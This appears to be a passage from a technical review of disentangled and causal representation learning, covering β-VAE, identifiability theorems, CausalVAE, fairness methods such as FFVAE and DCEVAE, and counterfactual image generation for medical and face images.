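where q(z) is the distribution of codes across the whole dataset. Penalising the second part encourages independent latents. Penalising the first part, the information that the code holds about the image, makes reconstructions worse. If β is too high, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the factors.

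Higgins and colleagues themselves warned that an independent latent won't necessarily match a factor that people recognise. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) suggested why latents might match such factors anyway. Some factors affect reconstruction more than others, so encoding them more precisely improves reconstruction more. The encoder can set the precision of each latent separately but cannot correlate their errors, so giving each factor its own latent is efficient. In an experiment with white shapes on a black background, a model with very little capacity encoded only position. As capacity grew, it added size, then shape and finally rotation. But this model received the true factors as inputs, so the experiment shows which factors are worth encoding first and doesn't show that a network would find them.

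On CelebA, the β-VAE learned latents for skin colour and image saturation without labels. Changing another latent turned an elderly man into a younger woman, so using it to change a person's sex would also change their age.

### The impossibility theorem

Training on more images would not necessarily teach a model to represent age and sex separately. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that without labels or further assumptions, a model that mixes the factors can fit the data just as well as one that separates them.

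Suppose that pictures of a disc depend on its size z₁ and brightness z₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A second model could use a and b as its latents, with a decoder that first recovers z₁ and z₂ from them and then draws the same disc. Both models generate the same pictures with the same frequencies, but in the second model, changing a alone changes both size and brightness.

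The theorem states that, for any two or more independent latents z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof constructs such an f in four steps.

1. Replace each latent value with its cumulative probability, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
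2. Convert each uniform value into a standard normal one.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. This mixes all the components but leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original distribution.

There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many mixed models.

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but a method could still succeed if its built-in biases suited the images. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.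 Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59% of trials.

In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets.

### Correlated factors

The β-VAE assumes that the factors are independent, but factors can be correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) use this example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* to show that correlation makes the problem worse.

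Suppose height and foot length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.9, their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the data are normally distributed, a model with one latent for overall size and another for the mismatch between height and foot length can fit them perfectly. A model with separate, independent latents for height and foot length would fit worse, because it would generate far too many tall people with small feet. This differs from the disc example, where the separated model fit as well as the mixed one. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can fit the data perfectly only if its latents mix the factors.

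Their experiments used 4,260 models and datasets in which they could control the correlations. In one set of computer-generated scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, an entanglement score for this pair averaged 0.38, compared with about 0.09 for a typical other pair. Without the correlation, the score for size and viewing angle was 0.08. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets for which they reported this score (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16).

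The model they examined most closely had learned one latent that followed the correlation and one that ran across it, much like overall size and mismatch. It could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. This is encouraging for augmentation, which needs such combinations. However, no single latent controlled size alone. A linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15.

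Correlated factors stay correlated even with complete labels. In the skewed CheXpert sample, where 95% of women and 5% of men had effusion, a latent that correctly encodes sex also predicts effusion. The latents for sex and effusion can be independent only if at least one of them is inaccurate. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) therefore proposes conditional independence as the goal, meaning that among patients of the same sex, the part of the code for sex should be independent of the rest of the code.

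### Independent mechanisms instead of independent factors

Causal representation learning drops the requirement that the factors be independent. Schölkopf and colleagues instead require a code that follows the causal factorisation

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) = ∏ P(Sᵢ | PAᵢ)

where PAᵢ are the parents of Sᵢ. The noise terms should be independent, and it should be possible to change each mechanism without changing the others. In the X-ray graph used earlier, age affects effusion, so the two factors should be correlated while their noise terms are not. Ordinary disentanglement is the special case in which the graph has no arrows between factors.

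Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a model in which an encoder turns the image into noise values, the mechanisms turn the noise into causal factors, and a decoder turns the factors into an image. They acknowledge that images alone do not determine the noise, for much the same reason as in the impossibility theorem.

Independent noise is also a strong assumption, because it excludes confounders. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) considers images in which certain digits mostly appear in certain colours because of a common cause. Neither shape nor colour affects the other, so intervening on one should not change the other. A model with independent noise can reproduce their correlation only by adding an arrow between them. If that arrow runs from shape to colour, changing a 1 into a 7 will wrongly change the colour too.

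### CausalVAE

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of this kind. Its main example is a set of pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The angles of the pendulum and the light determine the shadow's position and length.

The encoder takes an image and its labels and produces a noise value ε for each factor. A causal layer then computes the factors z from the noise, using a linear structural causal model:

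z = Aᵀz + ε, so z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

The entry Aⱼᵢ of the matrix A is the strength of the arrow from factor j to factor i, or zero if there is no arrow, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists if the graph has no cycles.

For example, suppose smiling (z₁) affects how far the mouth is open (z₂) with strength 0.8. Then z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂. If ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.2, both factors equal 1. Across many faces, the factors are correlated even though the noise values are independent.

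A second layer recomputes each factor from its parents:

zᵢ = gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z) + εᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the column of A that lists the arrows into factor i. Multiplying Aᵢ by z entry by entry masks every factor that is not a parent of factor i by setting it to zero. The function gᵢ is mildly nonlinear, which Yang and colleagues found more stable than a linear layer. The decoder then generates the image from the recomputed factors.

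Interventions happen in the mask layer. Removing the smile in the example means fixing z₁ at 0 before and after this layer. Ignoring g, the mouth becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, where the added 0.2 is the person's own noise value, which stays the same. Closing the mouth by setting z₂ to 0 leaves the smile at 1, since no arrow runs from mouth to smile. As the equation is written, one pass through the layer updates only the direct children of the changed factor, so a longer causal chain needs more passes.

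The labels are an input to the encoder and also determine the prior, which centres each latent on the label of its own concept. This ties the first latent to smiling rather than to a mixture of concepts. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model recovers the true latents up to changes such as rescaling and shifting. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) points out that the proof relies on this label-dependent prior.

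The third use is to learn A. One training penalty applies when A predicts labels poorly from the labels of their parents, and another rules out cycles. On CelebA, the learned arrows converged to those Yang and colleagues assumed to be true. However, an association between smiling and an open mouth does not by itself show which causes the other.

The table shows how closely the latents agree with the labels, measured by the maximal information coefficient as a percentage. ConditionVAE uses labels but has no causal layer. The Flow images show water flowing out of a container. The two CelebA sets use different attributes.

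| Images | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 22.6 |
| Flow | 72.1 | 75.5 | 23.6 |
| CelebA, smile | 83.7 | 78.8 | 22.5 |
| CelebA, beard | 92.3 | 89.8 | 22.4 |

Most of the improvement over the β-VAE comes from the labels, which is unsurprising because the score measures agreement with those labels. The causal layer adds little, and on Flow the model without it scored better.

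The model's advantage is that intervening on a cause also changes its effects. When Yang and colleagues changed the pendulum's angle, the shadow moved correctly. On CelebA, changing the smile also changed the mouth, but changing the mouth did not change the smile. They judged this by inspecting generated images, which is reasonable for the shadow because known physics determines where it should fall, but is weaker evidence for faces because nobody knows the true counterfactual.

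### CausalDiffAE

In CausalVAE's equations, the decoder receives only the labelled factors. If these are four numbers for gender, smile, eyes and mouth, they cannot also describe the hair and background. *FlexCausal* (2026) relaxes this limit by giving each factor a block of several numbers and allowing more flexible noise distributions, though it still uses labels.

*Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes CausalDiffAE, a model that stores the remaining detail separately. An encoder extracts one noise value per factor, and neural networks compute the factors from these values, following a user-supplied causal graph. A deterministic diffusion process turns the whole image into a noise map, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that map, with the causal factors as an additional input at every step. To generate a counterfactual, one changes a factor,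 recomputes its descendants and decodes from the same noise map.

The training loss adds two KL terms to the usual diffusion loss, which is the error in predicting the noise added to an image. One KL term keeps the causal factors close to a prior that depends on the labels, and the other keeps the encoded noise close to a standard normal distribution. For partly labelled data, Komanduri and colleagues also describe a version that trains on all the images but uses the causal factors only for the labelled ones.

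This loss does not prevent the noise map from keeping some information about the labelled factors, a problem that Xing and colleagues raised about diffusion models in general. CausalDiffAE also assumes that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders.

### Which supervision is enough

Pairs of images can replace labels in training. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labeling which factor it was. Many of the models separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were correlated in the pairs just as they were in the rest of the data.

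In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result for causally related factors. Under mild assumptions, pairs of images taken before and after random, unknown interventions are enough to identify both the factors and the causal graph. They confirmed this on simple images, including simulated scenes of a robot arm.

The two images in such a pair share their exogenous noise, so the second is a counterfactual of the first. A robot can produce these pairs by moving one object at a time, but for sensitive attributes the method would need the counterfactual images it is supposed to generate.

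Unpaired data are easier to collect, because images taken under normal conditions don't have to be matched individually with images taken under interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews theorems about recovering the factors from such data. One theorem allows images to be a general nonlinear function of the factors and each intervention to change a single unknown factor, but it assumes the factors are related by linear equations with Gaussian noise. Others don't assume linear equations between the factors, or allow interventions on several factors at once if the data are a linear function of the factors. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), the data usually only narrow the factors down to a set of alternatives, which depends on the available interventions.

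Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) give guarantees for finite samples. They show that the number of interventions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so going from 10 factors to 100 would roughly double it. Each intervention may affect several unknown factors. But the result assumes that the data are a linear mixture of the factors. Images are not, because moving an object across a picture does not add a fixed pattern of pixels.

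Other recent work tries to replace labels with assumptions. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) requires each factor to equal a function of its parents plus independent noise, and explores how far this requirement can replace labels. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restricts how the factors act on the data and recovers them without a causal graph, which one could infer in a second stage. It also argues that an independent prior cannot explain why variational autoencoders tend to disentangle, contrary to the usual account of the β-VAE. Neither approach contradicts the impossibility theorem, which applies only without such restrictions, but it is difficult to know whether chest X-rays satisfy these restrictions.

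For medical images, labels are usually the practical choice, because hospital records contain age, sex and diagnosis. A model can use these as its causal variables and infer only the noise that accounts for the rest of the image. Even then, several counterfactuals may fit the data equally well.

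## Using separated factors to make predictions fair

If a code stores sex in one part and disease in another, it may be possible to make a diagnosis fair without generating any images. The classifier takes the code as its input instead of the X-ray. One can delete the part for sex, set it to the same value for everybody, or compute the prediction for each sex and average the results. How well this works depends on how completely the code separates sex from disease.

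### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied a setting in which the sensitive attribute is missing from the data, perhaps for privacy reasons. An image x depends on several independent factors, including the target y and the sensitive attribute s. A model first learns a code from unlabelled images. A classifier then learns to predict y from the code, using labels for y alone. The fairness criterion is demographic parity.

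Because y and s are independent here, a classifier that always got y right would satisfy parity. An imperfect classifier may not, because y can be easier to infer from the image in one group than in the other. The paper proves this with a one-pixel image, x = min(y, s), which is white only if y and s are both 1. Suppose each is 1 half the time, so the true rate of y = 1 is ½ in both groups. Then a white pixel means that y is 1, and a black pixel means that y is 1 with probability ⅓. Take a classifier that predicts 1 with these probabilities. When s = 0, the pixel is always black, so the classifier predicts 1 with probability ⅓. When s = 1, the pixel equals y, so the classifier predicts 1 with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

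A disease that shows up on men's X-rays but not on women's would behave like this. No code can fix the pixel example, because the only predictors that satisfy parity there ignore the pixel. Disentanglement could help in milder cases, where the image contains enough information about y. If one part of the code depends only on y and another only on s, the best classifier does not need the part that depends on s.

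Locatello and colleagues measured unfairness as the total variation distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of s, averaged over those values. The pixel classifier predicts 1 for half of all inputs, but for 1/3 of one group and 2/3 of the other, so its score is 1/6, or about 17%.

They applied this score to the 12,600 models from the study behind the impossibility theorem. For each model, they trained classifiers on 10,000 labelled examples, using every pair of factors as target and sensitive attribute. Average unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets. Higher scores on five of six disentanglement measures correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The correlation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, which measures whether each latent is useful for predicting only one factor.

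Disentangled codes also tend to give more accurate predictions, which could explain the correlation between disentanglement and fairness. To control for this, Locatello and colleagues took each model's scores and subtracted the average scores of the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlations became weaker but mostly survived. On one dataset, SmallNORB, they did not hold for four of the six measures, including DCI Disentanglement.

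A correlation across models does not show that making a particular model more disentangled would make it fairer. Some other property of the models could be responsible for both, and the paper warns that a different collection of models might give a different correlation. A developer in this setting also couldn't use a disentanglement score to choose a model, because calculating the score requires the true factors, including the attribute that nobody recorded.

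A developer could instead choose the classifier that predicts y most accurately. In repeated trials, this classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. But this result comes from data in which y and s are independent. In the skewed CheXpert samples, where sex predicts effusion, a classifier could score well on similarly skewed test data by using sex.

### The flexibly fair autoencoder

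When the training data do include the sensitive attributes, a model can learn to store each one in a known place. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, built a variational autoencoder that does this, called FFVAE. Its encoder produces a code b, with one number for each sensitive attribute, and a code z for everything else. Training maximises

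E[log p(x|z,b) + α log p(a|b)] − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The second rewards each bⱼ for predicting its own attribute aⱼ. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−bⱼ)), so bⱼ = 2 means a probability of 0.88. The third term penalises dependence between z and b, and among the components of b, but not among the components of z. The last term is the usual penalty for departing from the prior.

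The third term is hard to calculate directly, so a second network estimates it by trying to distinguish real codes from codes whose parts come from different images. If a strong network does no better than chance, the parts are independent.

To make a prediction fair with respect to attribute j, one deletes bⱼ or replaces it with random noise. To protect a group defined by a combination of attributes, such as older women, one deletes several parts. The same encoder can therefore serve users who disagree about which attributes are sensitive. It also doesn't need the attributes of new people as input, whereas the algorithm of Kusner and colleagues needs the sensitive attribute for every prediction.

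Creager and colleagues first used images of white shapes in which they had made shape correlate with horizontal position. The task was to predict position without depending on shape. Deleting the latent for shape removed almost all the gap in prediction rates between shapes and lowered accuracy only slightly. The other autoencoders they tried reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05.

On CelebA, the task was to predict heavy make-up, and the sensitive attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male". Neither FFVAE nor a β-VAE did better across all the subgroups, and for some subgroups none of the FFVAE settings tried gave a small gap. Parity is a strange goal for this task if women in the photographs wear heavy make-up more often than men.

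### Correlated with sex but not caused by it

Deleting a factor in this way aims at demographic parity, but it can fail to achieve counterfactual fairness when there is a confounder. In the earlier scalar example with an overlooked confounder, subtracting each group's average from X gave a code whose mean did not depend on A. Changing A for one person still changed that person's code by 8, because the subtraction removed both the 10 points that A causes and another 8 that are only correlated with A.

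In *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these two kinds of association. Their model, DCEVAE, requires someone to divide the features into those that A affects and those it doesn't. In their example, a woman who went to a women-only school would have gone to a different school if she had been a man, but she would still have been born in the same year.

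DCEVAE has a separate latent variable for each group of features. The latent u_d holds the noise behind the features that A affects, and must be independent of A. The latent u_r holds the noise behind the other features, and may correlate with A. The training penalty is

KL(q(a, u_r, u_d) ‖ q(a, u_r) q(u_d))

which is zero when u_d is independent of the pair (a, u_r), however strongly a and u_r are correlated. The decoder computes the unaffected features from u_r alone. If one changes A and decodes again, those features stay as they were.

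Kim and colleagues argue that a model with only one latent tends to fail in one of two ways. The latent may retain effects of A, as in an earlier model called CEVAE, so changing A has too little effect. A modified version, mCEVAE, forces the latent to have the same distribution in every group, which also removes information that only correlates with A. The decoder must then reproduce the correlation from A itself, so changing A has too large an effect.

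The split matters because a counterfactually fair predictor can use non-descendants of A, even if they correlate with A. Suppose the women in a dataset are younger on average than the men. A predictor that uses age may fail demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair with respect to sex because changing a person's sex would not change their age. A code that had to be independent of sex would lose some information about age.

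To get a fair classifier, Kim and colleagues penalize the difference between the model's predictions for a and for its opposite value, holding both latents fixed. They then generate a dataset from the model and train an ordinary classifier on it.

They tested the model without this penalty on the Adult dataset of census records, where the outcome is an income above $50,000. The effect of sex on the probability of a high income was 0.194 in the real data. DCEVAE estimated it as 0.183, mCEVAE as 0.148 and CEVAE as 0.095. Another method, given the full causal graph, came closer at 0.196.

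One test on CelebA added moustaches to photographs of women. An ordinary conditional autoencoder turned the women into men, because having a moustache and being male are correlated in the data, while DCEVAE usually kept them female. With each model's own reconstruction of the photograph as the reference, a classifier's accuracy on sex was 93.9% for DCEVAE and between 84.7% and 89.0% for three other autoencoders. The moustaches were less convincing, since the classifier's accuracy on the moustache label was only about 50%.

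DCEVAE would make the same error of 8 points in the scalar example. It assumes that the noise behind X, a feature that A affects, is independent of A, but the confounder acts on that noise. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) also divides the code into a sensitive part and a part that preserves known causal relations among the other features. Its predictor uses only the second part, so it too depends on whether that part is free of sensitive information.

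### Using both versions of a person

*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) gives the predictor a person's actual and counterfactual features together, instead of deleting the effects of A. The method has four steps.

1. Infer the noise u from the person's features and A.
2. Compute the person's features under every other value of A.
3. Combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, meaning one that ignores their order, such as the average.
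4. Train a predictor on the result and u.

For the person with X=57, the counterfactual is 67, the average of the two is 62 and the noise is 7. Starting from the counterfactual person gives the same average and noise. Any predictor that uses only these two numbers is counterfactually fair, provided the causal model is right.

The table shows logistic regression results on the Adult data, with counterfactuals from a DCEVAE-type autoencoder. The last column is the average change in the predicted value when a person's sex changes.

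| Method | Accuracy | Change with sex |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Counterfactuals added to the training set | 80.5% | 0.185 |
| Penalty on the change | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| Only non-descendants of sex and noise | 78.6% | 0, by construction |
| Average of both versions, and noise | 79.3% | 0.016 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points compared with no constraint, but raised it by 0.7 points compared with dropping the descendants. With a simpler autoencoder as the causal model, that gain was about 3.5 points. On the law school data with DCEVAE, however, the predictions still changed by 0.108 when sex was changed, compared with 0.134 for the unconstrained predictor. The proof of fairness assumes exact counterfactuals, but the autoencoders produce only approximate ones.

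In an exact causal model, u already determines both versions of the features, so averaging them adds no information. Averaging can still improve accuracy by putting the information in a form that a simple predictor can use more easily. In a simulation where Zuo and colleagues knew the true model, adding the average reduced the squared error of a linear regression from 0.79 to 0.47, and the predictions remained perfectly fair. With real data, accuracy may also improve because the actual features contain details that the autoencoder failed to capture in u. Some of those details may be effects of sex, which would make the predictions less fair.

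Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead of the inputs. They assume that U is independent of A and that X and A together determine U exactly. They then prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor applies the best unconstrained predictor to the factual and counterfactual versions of a person and averages the two predictions, weighting each by the share of the population with that version's value of A.

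This also gives the smallest possible cost of perfect fairness. For squared error, the cost is

Var(A) · E[(E[Y | U, A=1] − E[Y | U, A=0])²]

Suppose the groups are equally large and A raises everybody's expected outcome by 10. Var(A) is 0.25, so making the prediction fair increases the expected squared error by 0.25 × 100 = 25. The fair prediction lies halfway between the two expected outcomes, so it is off by 5 in either direction. For classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, the expected loss increases by I(A; Y | U), the information that A gives about Y once U is known.

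If sex has no effect on whether a patient has fluid around the lungs, this loss of accuracy can be zero. That fits the case for counterfactual fairness in diagnosis, but the assumption that U is independent of A fails in the skewed CheXpert samples, because the disease is part of what the X-ray reveals besides sex and correlates strongly with sex.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the unfairness that inaccurate counterfactuals can cause. If each counterfactual is within a distance ε of the truth, and the predictor's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, then changing A changes the final prediction by at most Lε. They caution that image generators may introduce large errors because they are usually not based on a causal model. Unlike deleting a factor, averaging also requires a counterfactual for every new patient, which for images means running a generator each time.

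*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to predictors that output a set of possible answers. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use a version of counterfactual fairness that draws new noise for the counterfactual. They show that this version is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of the latent variable. Their method adjusts a regression's outputs after training. Their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

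### Leakage

Deleting the part of a code that stores sex doesn't help if a classifier can infer sex from the rest. This problem is called leakage, and simple checks can miss it. Suppose A is sex, coded as 0 or 1, z₁ is a random bit, and z₂ equals z₁ when A=0 and the opposite of z₁ when A=1. Each bit alone is independent of A, and a linear regression of A on both bits finds no relationship. But together the bits determine A, because they differ exactly when A=1.

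The usual test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from what remains. Creager and colleagues did this for shape in their synthetic images and found that a larger α made shape harder to recover. Training b more strongly to store the attribute thus also helped keep it out of z.

*FairSplit* (2026), which divides a code into a "fair" part and a sensitive part, shows how much the choice of probe matters. On features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, a linear probe predicted the sensitive attribute from the fair part with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. A non-linear probe recovered the attribute in every setting tested.

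Two recent methods for chest X-rays try to prevent leakage during training. *Stride-Net* (2026) trains its encoder against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the code. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) learns one code for disease and another for age, sex and ethnicity, penalises correlation between them, and keeps only the disease code for diagnosis. As the two-bit example shows, the disease code can still contain information about sex even when the correlation is low.

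Removing all leakage would often be a mistake. In the CheXpert sample where 95% of the women and 5% of the men had effusion, a perfect diagnosis predicts sex with 95% accuracy. A code that contained only the diagnosis would therefore fail the probe test, and an encoder could pass only by discarding information about the disease. A better test is whether a probe can predict sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

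*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the code into four parts: one for the target, one for the sensitive attribute, one for information the two share, and one for everything else. Two additional classifiers learn to predict the sensitive attribute from the target code and the target from the sensitive code, while the encoder learns to make both predictions as uncertain as possible. Another training term discourages the shared part from holding all the information.

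CAD-VAE had higher accuracy and a smaller violation of equalised odds than six other methods on all four image datasets tested. When predicting smiles on CelebA with sex as the sensitive attribute, its accuracy was 93.9%, against 89.2% for FFVAE. But on every dataset, at least one other method came closer to demographic parity. This is understandable because CAD-VAE's classifier for the target uses the shared part as well as the target part, so information about the sensitive attribute can still reach the prediction.

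Whether that is fair depends on what the shared part contains. Ma and colleagues describe it as a common cause of the target and the sensitive attribute. A common cause would not change if a person's sex were different, so a counterfactually fair classifier could use it. But when they generate faces of the other sex, they also replace the shared part, which adds make-up to women and moustaches to men. This treats the shared part as an effect of sex, which a counterfactually fair classifier generally could not use. DCEVAE avoids the ambiguity because someone must specify which features sex affects. CAD-VAE does not require this, but the correlations it learns from are not enough to show which interpretation is right.

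## Generating a counterfactual image step by step

Most generators of counterfactual images require someone to specify in advance what sex affects, by drawing a causal graph. They have two parts. The first is a structural causal model of named attributes such as age, sex and effusion. The second is an image mechanism,

x = f(pa, u)

which produces the image x from its parents pa and exogenous noise u. In a brain scan, u includes the folds of the cortex and the settings of the scanner.

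To generate a counterfactual, one first applies abduction, action and prediction to the attributes, then produces the image from the new attributes and the original u.

### Making a digit thicker

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built a general version of this design. They tested it with Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with tools for measuring and changing properties such as stroke thickness. They created images in which thickness t affects intensity i, the brightness of the strokes:

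t = 0.5 + ε_T

i = 191 · s(0.5ε_I + 2t − 5) + 64

x = the digit ε_X, redrawn with thickness t and intensity i

Here s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so the intensity lies between 64 and 255. The noise ε_I has a standard normal distribution, and ε_X is an ordinary handwritten digit.

Suppose a digit has thickness 2 and intensity 136. Solving the second equation gives ε_I = 1, so the digit is somewhat brighter than usual for its thickness. If we set the thickness to 3 and keep the noise, the intensity becomes 191 · s(1.5) + 64, or about 220. A digit with thickness 3 and ε_I = 0 would have an intensity of 204. The counterfactual image shows the same digit in the same handwriting, but thicker and brighter.

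The model learned from the images, their measured thickness and intensity, and the causal graph, without being given these equations. Pawlowski and colleagues used flows for thickness and intensity, so they could recover those noise values exactly. They used a variational autoencoder for the image, and its decoder predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. Generating a counterfactual takes four steps.

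1. Encode the image, together with its thickness and intensity, into a short code z (16 numbers in this experiment).
2. Decode z with the actual attributes and compute what the decoder missed in each pixel, e = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa).
3. Change the thickness and recompute the intensity, keeping ε_I.
4. Decode z with the new attributes pa′ and put the missed detail back: x′ = μ(z, pa′) + σ(z, pa′) · e.

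The image noise u is therefore the pair (z, e). In the experiments σ was constant, which simplifies the result to

x′ = x + [μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa)]

For example, if a pixel has the value 180 and the decoder predicts 170 with the old attributes and 210 with the new ones, its counterfactual value is 220. The formula adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the original, so the result can keep fine detail even if the decoder's images are blurry. However, e is tied to fixed pixel positions, so if the change moves an edge, the detail the decoder missed at the old edge stays where it was.

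Pawlowski and colleagues knew the true equations, so they could compare the results with true counterfactuals. They increased each digit's thickness by 2, more than three standard deviations. The full model's average pixel error was 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to intensity had an error of 31.8, because it made the digits thicker but not brighter. A third model, which ignored both attributes when drawing the image, left the digit unchanged and had an error of 41.6. The model without the arrow reconstructed the original images slightly better than the full model (4.26 against 4.43), so good reconstructions did not indicate good counterfactuals.

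Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on 13,750 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, after reducing the images to 64 by 64 pixels. When they raised a patient's age in the model, the brain shrank and the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in its centre, grew slightly, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisable. The true counterfactuals are unknown for these scans, so they judged the generated images by eye.

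Categorical variables need a different kind of abduction, because a yes-or-no label doesn't determine its noise. In the method that Pawlowski and colleagues describe, each category gets a score plus random noise, and the category with the highest total is selected. Abduction draws noise values consistent with the observed category. Suppose making a patient older raises the probability of effusion from 20% to 50%. A patient who had effusion keeps it, because the change only made it more likely. A patient without effusion gets it with probability (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 37.5%.

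### New faces from CausalGAN

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier model that generates images without abduction. The researchers trained generative adversarial networks in two stages on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. First, a network with the same structure as the causal graph learned to generate labels, so that gender could affect moustache but not the reverse. A second network then learned to generate a face from a set of labels and random numbers.

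Nearly all generated faces selected for the moustache label are men. Forcing the label with do(moustache=1) leaves the gender distribution unchanged, so about as many women appear as before, now with moustaches. CelebA has no women labelled as having moustaches, so the network had to extrapolate. The theory behind the model requires every combination of labels to occur in the data, and Kocaoglu and colleagues found that the extrapolation worked only if they didn't train the network for very long.

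They also had to stop the generator from producing the same few typical faces for each set of labels. They trained a second labelling network on only the generated faces, and penalised the generator if that network could predict the labels too easily. As training progressed, this penalty began to conflict with the goal of generating faces that matched their labels, so they gradually reduced it.

CausalGAN has no step that recovers the random numbers behind a given photograph, so it can generate images of new people under an intervention but not a counterfactual version of that photograph. These images can still fill gaps in a training set, but they can't be used to test whether a classifier would have treated a particular person differently.

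### What each mechanism recovers as noise

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the image mechanisms in use and the noise each one recovers. The table adds each mechanism's main weakness.

| Image mechanism | Noise recovered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Short code and pixel residual | Blurs larger images |
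| Hierarchical autoencoder | Several layers of codes and pixel residual | May ignore the new attributes |
| Adversarial network with an encoder | One short code | Loses the person's likeness |
| Diffusion | Noise map the size of the image or its compressed version | Noise may retain the old attribute |
| Flow on pixels | Noise map the size of the image | Expensive at high resolution |
| Flow on a compressed image | Noise map the size of the compressed image | Loses what the compression discards |

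Some mechanisms recover several kinds of noise at once. One diffusion model listed by Vishnubhatla and colleagues infers a noise map, a code for the image's content and a sequence of guidance tokens from the same image. They conclude that the recovered noise is a property of the model rather than of the image. Two generators can therefore keep different features of the same patient fixed.

The hierarchical autoencoder was a response to low resolution. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, point out that the autoencoder of 2020 had little capacity and left almost no randomness in the pixels, which partly explains why it generated poor images from random codes. They replaced the single code with a stack of codes z_L, …, z_1. The decoder starts from a small learned array h and refines it layer by layer:

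h_i = h_(i+1) + f_i(z_i, pa)

Each layer receives the attributes as well as its own code. The distribution of the codes doesn't depend on the attributes, so the codes can serve as exogenous noise. In a second version, the distribution does depend on the attributes, which makes the codes effects of the attributes, so the model must recompute them for every counterfactual. The second version usually followed the requested attributes more closely but was more likely to change the individual.

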